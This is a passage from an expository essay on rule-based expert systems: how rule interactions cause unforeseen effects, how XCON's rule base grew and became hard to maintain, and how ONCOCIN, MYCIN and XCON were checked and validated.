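Suppose an employee with level 2 clearance has three laptops that require level 2, and a clerk assigns a fourth. The employee's clearance drops to level 1, and the employee loses all four laptops. The clerk sees only a message that the assignment succeeded. Each workflow makes sense as a policy, and the clerk followed the visible rules correctly. The termination test would also flag a possible loop here, because taking equipment away changes its assignment, and a change of assignment triggers the first workflow. This loop must end, at the latest when the employee has no equipment left.

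Even a small rule base can have many such links. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses a set of 25 business rules that contains four chains in which one rule activates another. Some pairs of rules also write to the same field in response to the same event. The platform runs each pair in a fixed order, so the database records only the later value. The result is the same every time, but someone who reads only one of the two rules can't tell whether the database will record its value.

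In homes, the links between rules can be physical. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes an apartment with three automations. One runs a robot vacuum every day, another records that somebody is present when a sensor at the entrance detects movement, and a third unlocks the front door during the day when somebody is recorded as present. The vacuum crosses the entrance hall, the sensor detects it, and the door unlocks while nobody is home.

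A person who had all of an OPS5 program's rules, its starting facts and its conflict resolution strategy could in principle work out what would happen, except where the engine chooses arbitrarily. The same information would not be enough in this apartment, because no rule states that the vacuum's route passes the sensor. Rules can also trigger each other in a loop by changing a room's temperature. A heater warms the room until a motorised window opens, the room cools, and the heater comes on again.

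Marghalani and colleagues distinguish these conflicts from direct contradictions, such as one rule that turns an oven on while another turns it off. A program can find a direct contradiction by comparing the rules' text. To find the others, SHACR stores a map of the rooms, the devices and each device's physical effects, and a language model uses this map to look for conflicts.

SHACR was tested on 203 rules in 70 apartments, about three per apartment. The language model's F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a detector finds every conflict and raises no false alarms, was 0.59 without the map and 0.79 with it. Adding a balanced set of worked examples raised the score with the map to 0.95, but examples barely helped without the map. This suggests that much of the missing information was outside the rules. Since the 203 rules came from a controlled test set, the study doesn't show how often such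 conflicts occur in real homes.

### Grouping rules by subtask

XCON's builders limited which rules could fire at a given time by dividing the configuration task into subtasks, such as assigning power supplies or filling a cabinet, and giving each rule a condition that named its subtask. A rule started a new subtask by adding that subtask's name to working memory. OPS5's other conflict resolution strategy, MEA, suits this arrangement because it first compares how recently the facts that satisfy each rule's first condition were added or changed. If that condition names the subtask, the engine fires rules from the most recent subtask until none of them can fire.

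With this structure, a new rule about power supplies competes directly only with other rules for the same subtask. As a result, *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports, on average only three of XCON's 666 rules could fire immediately after any given rule, not counting rules that only printed results. McDermott also explains that the subtasks were loosely coupled and came in a definite order, so the program could usually complete one without undoing it later. The main exception was arranging certain circuit boards, where XCON sometimes had to try several sequences.

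A typical configuration that needed no such retries took about 800 rule firings, so foreseeing an entire run would still require many predictions. Someone who predicted each firing with 99 percent accuracy, and whose errors were independent, would get the whole sequence right about once in 3,100 attempts. They would not always need the exact sequence, because the order often made no difference, but they would need to know when it mattered.

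Grouping rules also creates unstated assumptions. McDermott notes that a rule in a group could assume certain things about the state of the configuration, so it needed fewer conditions. This made the rules shorter, but a maintainer who changed an earlier subtask could break one of these assumptions. Davis and King describe a similar problem, which they call implicit context, in systems that try their rules in a fixed order. A rule late in the list may be right only because earlier rules have already handled the exceptions.

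Subtasks also pass their results to later ones. In an XCON run reproduced in the slides from the University of Hamburg, the program is assigning a power supply at the 269th rule firing and cables at the 1,135th. A mistake in an early subtask could therefore stay hidden for hundreds of firings. In the small configurer, a maintainer could move the Cable rule into a separate subtask that begins once every drive has a place. The Cable rule would then never compete with the rules that place drives, but the disk drive would still be in Cabinet B, and the order would still lack a cable.

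## What happened to XCON as its rule base grew?

Dividing the task into subtasks worked well for XCON in 1980, when it had fewer than a thousand rules and a small group at Carnegie Mellon had written nearly all of them. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. It still configured orders satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it harder and harder to modify.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

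The rule counts for the first two years come from McDermott's history of the project. The next counts come from *R1 And Beyond*, a talk Stephen Polit gave in 1983 as a Digital employee. The 1986 figure is from Bobrow and colleagues, and the 1987 figure is from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
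| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version for Digital's 50-order trial |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version |
| December 1980 | 850 | Several new capabilities added |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own group takes over maintenance |
| 1983 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor |

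McDermott also published a count of 772 rules for June 1980, but that was for the original OPS4 program, not its OPS5 replacement. The jump from 3,500 to 6,200 in one year is suspiciously steep. The two sources may have counted differently, or the earlier figure may have been out of date when it appeared.

Much of the early growth came from rules for special situations. In April 1979 the prototype could configure simple orders correctly, and McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September the rule base had tripled. He concluded that special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

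In a test on 20 orders, the program used this knowledge unevenly. McDermott found that, excluding rules that printed results, about 31 percent of the rules fired on every order and 32 percent fired on none. He had tried to get the exceptions from experts in advance, and they had assured him they had told him everything relevant. When they saw the program break a condition they had never mentioned, they usually thought the condition was obvious.

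New products added to the growth, but a new component often needed only a new entry in the database of component descriptions, which XCON kept outside the rule base. The database had 420 components in 1979. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, puts the later number at about 20,000. XCON therefore went from nearly two rules per component to about one rule for every three components.

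Digital also extended XCON to other computers. In October 1980, two Digital employees added the VAX-11/750, which had much in common with the VAX-11/780 that XCON already configured. The next target was the older PDP-11 family, which had more than ten times as many components and looser constraints on how they could fit together. McDermott thought if his group had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted the program.

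The group Digital set up in 1980 had 12 people. Five maintained and extended the rules, three collected data on components, three worked on fitting the program into the company's procedures, and one managed the group. According to McDermott, the people who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, and by January 1981 the group was ready to take over all further development.

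Polit remembered a harder transition, in which most members of the group were engineers with no background in AI, none of them knew the rule language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to avoid repeating the experience. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

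XCON was still worth a lot of money to Digital. The course notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was estimated to save $25 million a year. They don't itemize the savings or compare them with the cost of maintenance, so they don't show whether each rule became more expensive to maintain as the rule base grew. Digital kept investing in such programs. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) looks back on a decade of building configuration systems, of which XCON was the first.

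### The rewrite of 1980

McDermott's group rewrote XCON only about a year after finishing the prototype, when OPS5 became available with a more convenient way of writing conditions. A direct translation from OPS4 would have taken a few weeks. But the program had accumulated a lot of knowledge that nobody had planned for, and McDermott saw that some of it was redundant, that it sometimes used many rules where one general rule would do, and that it did some easy things in a roundabout way. He and three colleagues therefore spent about four person-months rebuilding it. The new version could do more than the old one with two-thirds as many rules.

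| Change | Rules (approximate) |
|---|---|
| OPS4 version | 750 |
| Removing tests for whether a subtask was finished | −100 |
| Removing rules that fetched further facts about a component | −50 |
| Merging, generalising and simplifying rules | −150 |
| Replacing two pieces of ordinary code with rules | +25 |
| Adding new capabilities | +25 |
| OPS5 version | 500 |

The tests for whether a subtask was finished had never been necessary. If no rule in a subtask could fire, the program had done everything it could there, and one general rule could move it to the next subtask. OPS5 made the 50 fetching rules unnecessary. It let a rule match part of a component's description, so the program could fetch the whole description once and keep it in working memory as a single fact.

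The 150 rules that the group eliminated by merging and simplifying are more informative about how growth affects a rule base. McDermott had corrected many of the prototype's mistakes using what he called rule splitting. When an expert objected to something the program did, McDermott found the responsible rule and asked what the expert would have done instead and how they would have known to do it. If the program already had the relevant information, he only had to copy the rule and add a condition to the copy.

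Suppose an expert points out that a certain disk drive runs hot and needs an empty slot above it. The maintainer copies the rule for placing disk drives, adds a condition that names the drive, and changes the action to leave the extra slot. Over the next few months, the experts notice two more drives with the same problem, and the maintainer makes two more copies. Each change is quick and safe. But when Digital introduces a cabinet with different slot numbering, somebody has to find and edit all four rules. A single rule about hot drives would have been better, but when the maintainer made the first copy, nobody knew that other drives would have the same problem.

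McDermott concluded from this that a program for such a task had to grow piece by piece, because experts could supply much of their knowledge only when they saw a mistake. But growing this way was likely to leave a rule base "convoluted and thus, from a human maintainer's point of view, less intelligible". Once a group had collected most of the relevant knowledge, it could make the program much clearer by rewriting it with the whole task in view. He did not know how many rewrites XCON would need, but expected more than one.

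He did not conclude that ordinary code would have been better. In the first version, his group had written two subtasks as LISP procedures because the experts insisted that everything relevant to those subtasks was already known. The experts were wrong, and the group replaced both procedures with rules.

### New capabilities that left the old rules alone

In the second half of 1980, XCON's rule base grew from about 500 rules to 850. About 100 of the new rules added knowledge that problem reports from the factories had shown was missing. The others gave the program three new capabilities.

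A factory manager asked for the first of these in July 1980. About a fifth of the orders lacked some component, and XCON always added what was missing, as its builders had intended. But the factory assembled whatever it could from an incomplete order while somebody asked the customer about the rest, so the technicians couldn't use a diagram that included components the customer hadn't ordered. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital changed the program to configure such an order twice, the second time leaving out the components that depended on missing ones. The change took about 50 rules and less than a person-month.

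The factory then wanted XCON to handle large orders in which a customer bought many nearly identical machines and had special requirements for them. The group at Carnegie Mellon added about 100 rules that detected when one of these requirements applied and changed working memory so that the result would satisfy it. The ordinary rules then continued from there. Another 100 rules arranged the cabinets in the customer's room, which the program had previously treated as a straight line of unlimited length.

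The first two were the unplanned additions that needed almost no changes to existing rules. McDermott took this as evidence that rule-based languages suit programs that grow incrementally.

This finding is compatible with the lesson he drew from the rewrite. The additions were easy in the sense that the group edited few old rules, which is syntactic modularity, but the rule base had become convoluted and hard to read as a whole. The ease of adding rules partly caused this, because a maintainer who can add a rule without editing the others can also add it without reading them. The maintainer is then less likely to notice an old rule that would cover the new case if it were slightly more general.

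The rules for customers' special requirements also show how adding rules can make existing ones harder to understand without changing them. Someone reading the ordinary rules for placing a component could not tell from them that another group of rules might already have changed the facts the placement rules tested.

The timing of the additions may have helped, because the group made them just after tidying up the rule base. But McDermott also says that the 1979 growth required no major changes to existing knowledge, yet this growth led to the rewrite. So the number of old rules that people have to edit is a poor early warning of trouble.

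### What made the rules hard to change

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON was getting harder to change. If half of its 6,200 rules changed in a year, about 60 changed each week. The rules had to keep up with the products XCON configured, so the rate of change was not itself a sign that the rule base was failing. But it meant that people constantly had to understand rules somebody else had written.

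XCON's rules for power supplies, which McDermott printed in 1980, show why this could be difficult. The ordinary rule, roughly, puts a module's power supply in the cabinet with the module if there is space for it and a power supply is available. One type of module, the unibus adaptor, also needs a particular regulator. A special rule for these adaptors also requires that a regulator be available, and puts both the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet. If no regulator is available, a third rule adds one to the order.

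For a unibus adaptor, the special rule matches all the same facts as the ordinary rule plus one more, so the engine selects the special rule. Without the special rule, the ordinary rule would give the adaptor a power supply but no regulator. The ordinary rule is therefore a rule for every module except unibus adaptors, but its conditions don't state the exception. If a maintainer narrows the special rule to certain models of adaptor, the ordinary rule will apply to all the other models and leave out their regulators.

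In 1980 the rules about equipment had between seven and eight conditions on average, and about two of these tied the rule to its subtask. Those conditions were easy to recognise because they followed a standard pattern. As XCON grew, people found other ways to control the order in which rules fired, and these were harder to recognise.

Neumann summarises an analysis of XCON's code from around this time. The people working on the rules had increasing trouble getting them to fire in the proper order. One reason was that programmers had used various tricks over the years to force rules into a particular sequence, and the code had become inconsistent in style. Another was that some rules served more than one situation, so people who wanted to change one couldn't be sure what its original purpose had been.

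MYCIN's Rule 535 had a similar problem, because its age condition was there only to prevent a silly question. In both programs, conditions about the subject matter looked just like conditions about control. In XCON, though, someone might need to change such a rule the following week, and a mistake could end up in a customer's computer.

The ambiguity about purpose is the reverse of the problem McDermott found in 1980, when rules repeated each other. His group removed the duplicates, which left fewer places to edit. But one way to avoid repetition is to use one rule for several purposes, and then anyone who changes it for one purpose has to consider the others. Removing duplicates therefore helps only if the remaining rule states something truly general.

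Neumann blamed part of the trouble on rules themselves. He thought they suit tasks in which the program can choose each step from the immediate situation, without a specified overall order. In XCON, a mistake in placing one component could spoil later steps, so its builders needed an overall order and had to create it with conditions in the rules. Neumann thought this mismatch might not matter much in a small system but became significant in one as large as XCON.

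### How RIME made roles explicit

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME and began writing XCON's successor in it. Neumann describes three features, which correspond closely to the complaints about the old code.

- **Problem spaces.** Developers assigned rules with a common purpose to a problem space, which corresponded to a subtask. XCON already had subtasks, but in OPS5 they existed only as symbols that rules tested for.
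- **Methods.** Developers could give a problem space a standard sequence of steps, and RIME supplied rules that enforced it. They no longer needed tricks of their own to control the sequence.
- **Templates.** RIME had a fixed set of rule types, and a rule had to fit one of them. This limited differences in style and made it easier to see what a rule was for.

In one common method, the program proposed possible actions, eliminated unsuitable ones, applied an action, and then evaluated whether to repeat the process or leave the problem space.

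In the small configurer from the previous section, the Tape-first rule beat the Disk rule only because of an obscure comparison of the ages of facts. With RIME's method, one rule would propose placing the tape drive and another the disk drive. The maintainer would then add an elimination rule that drops the disk drive if both drives are candidates for the same slot. A later reader could see at once that this rule expresses a preference, and the result would not depend on which drive had entered working memory first.

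The order would still lack a cable, however, because the new preference would separate the disk drive from its controller. The evaluation step is an obvious place for the maintainer to check that every drive has a cable, but somebody has to think of adding that check. RIME made the role of each rule clearer and gave people more control over the order of firing, but it did not show them everything that a change might affect.

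Soloway and colleagues assessed whether XCON-in-RIME was likely to be easier to maintain than XCON. Digital was still writing the new program, so they evaluated its "potential" for enhanced maintainability. Their study came too early to compare the two programs after years of new products and staff changes, the conditions that had made XCON difficult to maintain.

Such a comparison also calls for care because XCON-in-RIME was a new version of an old program, and would probably have been clearer than the original even if Digital had written it in OPS5. In the 1980 rewrite, the group removed about 300 rules, but only about 50 of them became unnecessary because of OPS5's notation. The group removed the rest because people had reexamined the whole program with more knowledge of the task. Showing how much the language helped would require comparing XCON-in-RIME with an equally thorough rewrite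 in the old language, or following it until it had accumulated its own history of changes.

Engineers at AT&T later wrote that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and that dividing the rules into modules also allowed maintainers to specialise. A specialist needs to know fewer rules well, but changes that affect several modules then require several specialists.

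### How the story changed in retelling

Digital's difficulties soon became a standard example in papers about maintaining expert systems, and the descriptions became more dramatic. Soloway and colleagues had written that XCON performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. Four years later, Yen and colleagues repeated this assessment of its performance but called the maintenance problem a "nightmare". They were introducing their own system for making rules easier to maintain, so describing the problem as severe helped their argument.

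Digital rewrote XCON to make a working program easier to change. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory while Digital was already writing the replacement. The course notes imply that the program had stopped working. They report that XCON "suffered from the shortcomings of simple production-rule-based systems" and that expensive rewriting was needed to restore its operation. However, the same notes also credit it with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and large savings.

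The problem was probably still serious, since Digital created a new language and began to rewrite a rule base of thousands of rules in response. Polit called XCON dependable and far superior to the version that Carnegie Mellon had delivered, but also emphasised how much work it took to keep it that way. The earlier reports are consistent with a program that earned money and rarely failed but cost more to change each year.

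### Separating the products from the procedure

Digital considered moving away from rules well before it created RIME. In early 1981 two of its employees were building an experimental version of XCON based on frames, which are structured descriptions of objects and their properties. Other companies also took this approach. SICONFEX, which Siemens developed in 1985 to configure the operating systems of its process control computers, relied mainly on descriptions of objects, and rules played only a minor part. Neumann concluded from this and other systems that a configurer should store knowledge of products separately from knowledge of how to proceed.

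AT&T built a system on this principle for telephone equipment. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues describe the system, PROSE, and contrast it with XCON in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993). They thought the most serious drawback of XCON's rules was the effort needed to keep them current, consistent and valid. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and a configurator was of little use for a product if it could not order that product's new features.

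Developers wrote PROSE's product knowledge in C-Classic, a language for describing types of objects and the restrictions on them. For example, one type of equipment shelf has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, one that carries signals and one that monitors them. PROSE stores the restriction that the number of signal packs can be at most seven minus the number of monitoring packs.

If an engineer has chosen two monitoring packs, the program can use this restriction to work out that there is room for at most five signal packs. It can also use the restriction to reject a customer's list with two monitoring packs and six signal packs. The restriction doesn't specify which packs to install first, whereas an XCON rule usually specifies what to do at a certain point in building a configuration. To infer from an XCON rule which configurations are valid, a person would also need to know what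 had happened earlier and which other rules might fire first.

C-Classic also checked descriptions for contradictions and could find some before anyone ran the program. For example, if one description requires a shelf to have at least three monitoring packs, and a developer then defines a special version of that shelf with at most two, the program can detect from the definitions alone that no shelf can satisfy both. Wright and colleagues report that these checks greatly helped maintenance, and that product experts could relate to the descriptions with a little help. Experts joined code reviews, where they often cleared up misunderstandings about the products.

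The checks were possible partly because the language was limited. It couldn't express negation and had no full equivalent of "or", since these would have made some inferences too slow to be practical. Developers filled the gaps with computed restrictions, like the one for the shelf, and with simple forward-chaining rules. PROSE therefore still used rules, but to add information to descriptions rather than to control the whole process.

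This is a promising answer to the problem of control knowledge hidden in conditions, but the comparison with XCON is loose. The first product PROSE handled had thirteen types of equipment bay, each with up to four shelves, and perhaps 100,000 possible configurations, while XCON drew on a database of about 20,000 components. Wright and colleagues were also reporting on their own system soon after building it, and McDermott had been optimistic about XCON at the same stage. PROSE shows that a company could keep a configurer up to date without writing everything as rules, but not how the approach would have worked for Digital's products after ten years.

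### Could anybody predict what XCON would do?

People sometimes cite XCON as a program whose behaviour nobody could predict. Whether this is true depends on what they wanted to predict.

Predicting which rule would fire next was hard in general but often easy in a particular situation. McDermott wrote in 1980 that finding the exact average number of rules that could follow a given rule was "more or less impossible", because it would require tracing the effects of every possible order. But a subtask had about eight rules, and normally only rules from the current subtask could fire, so the average was at most about eight. In his 20 sample orders, a rule had about two different successors on average. The figure of three in the previous section was his assumption, chosen from this range.

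In each of five orders he analysed separately, between 69 and 84 percent of the rules that fired had only one successor. These figures overstate the program's predictability, because many of those rules fired only once and so could have only one successor. Still, the program was far from a system in which any of 700 rules might fire at any moment.

The quality of XCON's results was easier to predict. A factory could expect a usable configuration for most orders without knowing which rules would produce it. In the mid-1980s, XCON was accurate enough for Digital to depend on it. This confidence came from experience with many orders, but nobody could use that experience to predict which future orders would go wrong.

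The serious difficulty was predicting the effect of a change, and the evidence on this shifted as XCON grew. McDermott reported in 1980 that a change rarely had bad side effects, and that these were usually confined to rules in the same subtask. He thought this was because most rules depended on the presence of something in the configuration, not its absence. By the late 1980s, according to the analysis Neumann summarises, maintainers struggled to make rules fire in the right order and sometimes did not know what a rule was for.

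XCON's performance remained satisfactory despite thousands of changes a year, so some combination of foresight and testing must have worked. If the maintainers had been completely unable to predict the effects of their changes, they would soon have ruined the program unless tests caught nearly every mistake. It is fair to conclude that they could predict the effects of many changes, but that doing so took more and more effort and they could not count on getting it right.

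### How far does size explain the contrast with MYCIN?

MYCIN became known for explaining its reasoning, and XCON for being hard to maintain. The two programs differed in many ways besides their number of rules, so comparing them does not show that rules become opaque as their number grows.

| | MYCIN | XCON |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | About 450 | 6,200 in 1987 |
| Chaining | Backward | Forward |
| Task | Weighing evidence about a patient | Building a configuration |
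| Changes to the rules | Few after about 1978 | About half the rules every year |
| Use | Never in daily use | In regular use from January 1980 |

The direction of chaining affects how easily a person can find out what a rule is for. In MYCIN, the current goal at least partly explains why a rule is tried, whereas XCON's programmers had to use a rule's conditions to make it fire at the right time. Most of MYCIN's rules also only added evidence to a conclusion, so changing one was less likely to stop another from working. A backward-chaining program of 6,200 rules might therefore have been easier to maintain than XCON, although many of its rules would still have had the problems with overlapping evidence that Heckerman and Horvitz described.

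Regular use and the rate of change probably mattered at least as much as the size of the rule base. Factories reported mistakes to Digital and asked for capabilities that the builders had never considered, and new products kept arriving. Nobody put MYCIN's rules under that kind of pressure. If half of its 450 rules had changed every year for seven years, its developers would have made more than 1,500 changes, many of them to rules whose authors had left. Clancey found that outsiders had trouble modifying MYCIN's rules even without that pressure.

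People also judged MYCIN and XCON by different standards. The MYCIN group wanted to be able to trace the program's reasoning, whereas Digital's maintainers needed to predict what would happen whenever they changed a rule. MYCIN was not especially predictable either, since Davis usually found it easier to rerun a consultation than to work out the effect of a new rule.

XCON's history is better evidence about the effect of size than the comparison with MYCIN, because XCON's task and direction of chaining stayed the same. Changes rarely had bad side effects when the program had under 800 rules, and they were much harder to control when it had over 6,000. Size is plausibly part of the reason. XCON grew from 500 rules in June 1980 to 6,200 in 1987, which raised the number of ordered pairs in which one rule might affect another from about 250,000 to about 38 million. Subtasks kept most of those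 rules from competing directly, but an early subtask could still affect a later one through working memory.

However, the number of authors, the age of the code and the variety of products all increased along with the number of rules, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The rule base was already convoluted enough to need a thorough rewrite when it had only about 750 rules and was little more than a year old.

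## Could a large rule base be shown to be correct?

Digital's maintainers changed thousands of XCON's rules a year and could not always foresee a change's effects, so they needed some other way to know that the program still worked. One way is verification, which means looking for faults inside the rule base, such as rules that contradict each other. Another is validation, which means checking whether the program's answers are right for the task. In the packing program from the first section, verification could show that two rules choose different boxes for the same parcel. It would miss a rule that glass needs no padding if no other rule contradicted it, and catching that mistake would take someone who knows about glass.

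### Checking rules against one another

The Stanford group tried verification on ONCOCIN, a later program that advised physicians at the university's cancer clinic. The patients were on experimental treatments, each with a written protocol that specified the drugs, the tests and the reasons for reducing a dose. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the group was still writing them. They wanted a check they could run before the system was working. They also thought that even hundreds of test cases could rarely guarantee a rule base free of errors.

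The checker looked for four kinds of fault:

- **Conflict.** Two rules apply in the same situation but reach different conclusions.
- **Redundancy.** Two rules apply in the same situation and reach the same conclusion.
- **Subsumption.** Two rules reach the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions, so the simpler rule applies whenever the stricter one does.
- **Missing rules.** A situation calls for a conclusion, but no rule supplies one.

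ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's because they had no certainty factors and each rule specified the drugs and treatments it applied to. The checker first grouped the rules that settled the same question for the same drug and treatment. For each group, it collected the facts that the rules' conditions tested, made a table of every combination of their values, and marked which rules applied to each combination.

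One published table covers the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a treatment called CVP. The rules test whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of treatment, and whether this is the first cycle since significant radiation. These three yes-or-no facts make eight combinations. One rule had recently been added and another deleted, and the checker found that Rules 67 and 667 gave the same dose for one combination, Rules 69 and 600 gave different doses for another, and two combinations had no rule. The checker could draft a missing rule in English, with its conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert.

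Rules 76 and 80 also gave different doses for the same combination, but the checker correctly reported no conflict. Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only when the ordinary rules have failed. Like MYCIN's explanation program, the checker therefore needed accurate information about the engine as well as the rules.

During ONCOCIN's development, the checker pointed out rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because somebody had entered the wrong drug or treatment for a rule, which put the rule in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. While discussing why, the group realised that several yes-or-no facts would be better stored as different values of a single fact. The experts and knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues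 don't say how many faults the checker found or missed.

Of the problems the checker looked for, only conflicts between rules were certain to be mistakes. A redundant rule did no harm in ONCOCIN until somebody edited one copy and forgot the other, but in MYCIN it would have caused the same evidence to be counted twice. An expert might write a subsumed rule on purpose, so that a more specific finding added a little weight to a general one. Some gaps were also legitimate, since some combinations of conditions, such as male and pregnant, needed no rule. The checker therefore listed possible errors and left the expert to decide which were real.

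### How the tables grow

Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the size of the table. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give 1,048,576. An expert who spent ten seconds on each combination in the 20-condition table would need about 121 days of continuous work. Sorting the rules into separate sets first helps a great deal if the rules do fall into small sets, because two sets with ten conditions each need only 2,048 rows in total.

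ONCOCIN's checker also saved space by listing only the values that some rule mentioned. The treatment cycle number could be any whole number, but the Cytoxan rules mentioned only the first cycle, so the table had one row for "1" and one for "other". If the protocol had required a special dose in the sixth cycle and nobody had written a rule for it, the table would not have shown the omission.

Certainty factors caused a different difficulty in MYCIN, where an organism could be probably one thing and possibly another, and rules from several rows could succeed together. In ONCOCIN, a fact had one definite value, so a patient fitted exactly one row. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a more limited check in EMYCIN, the general version of MYCIN. When somebody entered or changed a rule, the program compared it with existing rules about the same property and reported direct contradictions and subsumption.

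A table could have helped with the small configurer that lost its cable. The Cable rule applies when a disk drive and its controller are in the same cabinet, so the table would have an empty row for a drive and controller in different cabinets. A maintainer who noticed that row could have spotted the problem, which the trace could not show. In a program like XCON, however, most rules describe what to do at one point in building a machine, so most empty rows would be harmless, and the maintainer would have to search through them for the one that mattered.

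Later checkers covered more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program that examined rule bases built with Lockheed's expert system software. Besides conflicts and redundancies, it looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules. Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, went further and translated the rules, how the rule language works, and facts about the subject into logical axioms. A theorem prover could then try to prove, for example, that a run always ends or that the system can never reach a certain state.

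A proof of this kind covers every case the axioms describe, which no number of test runs can do. But since no procedure can decide for every rule base whether it terminates, the prover may not find an answer. Someone also has to think of a property worth proving, and the proof depends on the accuracy of the stated facts about the subject.

### MYCIN against the specialists

The MYCIN group put most of its effort into validation, for which it had to decide what counted as a right answer. It used the judgment of experts because neither the patient's recovery nor the laboratory's findings were a suitable standard. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that some patients die despite the best available treatment, and others recover despite the wrong drug. The organism that the laboratory eventually found might also be a rare one that no reasonable doctor would have suspected.

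In the first trial, which Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved just under 75 percent of it. In a second trial, ten specialists, half of them from other institutions, again approved about 75 percent. This disappointed MYCIN's developers, who wanted 90 percent before anybody used the program on patients. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were really about whether computers belonged in medicine. Also, nobody knew how often specialists would approve of each other's advice under the same conditions.

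The third trial addressed both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN prescribed drugs from a written summary of each case, and so did five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

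Eight specialists from outside Stanford, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each specialist first wrote down their own choice, then marked each prescription as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

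| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
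| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but its lead of two ratings out of 80 is too small to show that it was better than the best of the faculty. It probably prescribed about as well as they did. Both MYCIN and the physicians who had treated the patients covered every organism, but MYCIN used drugs sparingly, while the physicians often gave several broad-spectrum antibiotics at once.

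The evaluators disagreed with each other so often that even a perfect program could not have scored near 100 percent, so a score of 65 percent is better than it looks. Reed Letsinger reanalysed the ratings in 1979 and found that two evaluators chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, there was no two-thirds majority either way. Evaluators rejected prescriptions identical to their own choice 15 times, perhaps because they disliked the dose, which they were supposed to ignore. When Letsinger used the evaluators' ratings to score their own recommendations, the average was 70 percent.

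The trial's weakness is its small size. A prescriber who misses a treatable organism in one patient out of ten has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten patients without a miss. Yu and colleagues chose a small number because each evaluator had to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions, and they report that the program had also done well in less formal tests on several hundred cases. Evaluators in the blinded trial judged only the choice of drugs. They did not test whether MYCIN's reasoning was sound, or what would happen if a busy physician typed in the facts instead of a researcher working from a careful summary.

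### Fifty orders and eight months of complaints

XCON should have been easier to validate, because a factory can check whether a computer fits together. In October and November 1979, Digital ran the program on its 50 most recent orders and asked six experts to examine the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and only two were at a level of detail human configurers normally worked out. The experts were extremely impressed and recommended using the program in at least one factory.

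The experts went through the orders in groups of ten. After each group, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the rules and component descriptions and reran the faulty orders with the next group, so no single version of the program processed all 50 orders. This was a sensible way to improve XCON, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a measurement.

McDermott's figures also show how small a sample 50 orders was. A typical configuration took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. If the choices were independent, there would be 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 478 digits, and 50 orders could follow at most 50 of them. That calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those sequences don't correspond to any order a customer would place, and many others end in the same machine. His earlier finding gives a more practical idea of the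 problem. Nearly a third of the rules never fired in a sample of 20 orders, so that sample could reveal little about them.

After the trial, people at Digital expected XCON to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. From May to December 1980, however, the factories sent in problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The engineer who investigated them found that they fell fairly evenly into five classes:

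- An incorrect description of a component in the database
- An incorrect rule
- Missing knowledge about configuration
- A mistake in the order data that somebody had entered
- A misunderstanding by the person who sent the report

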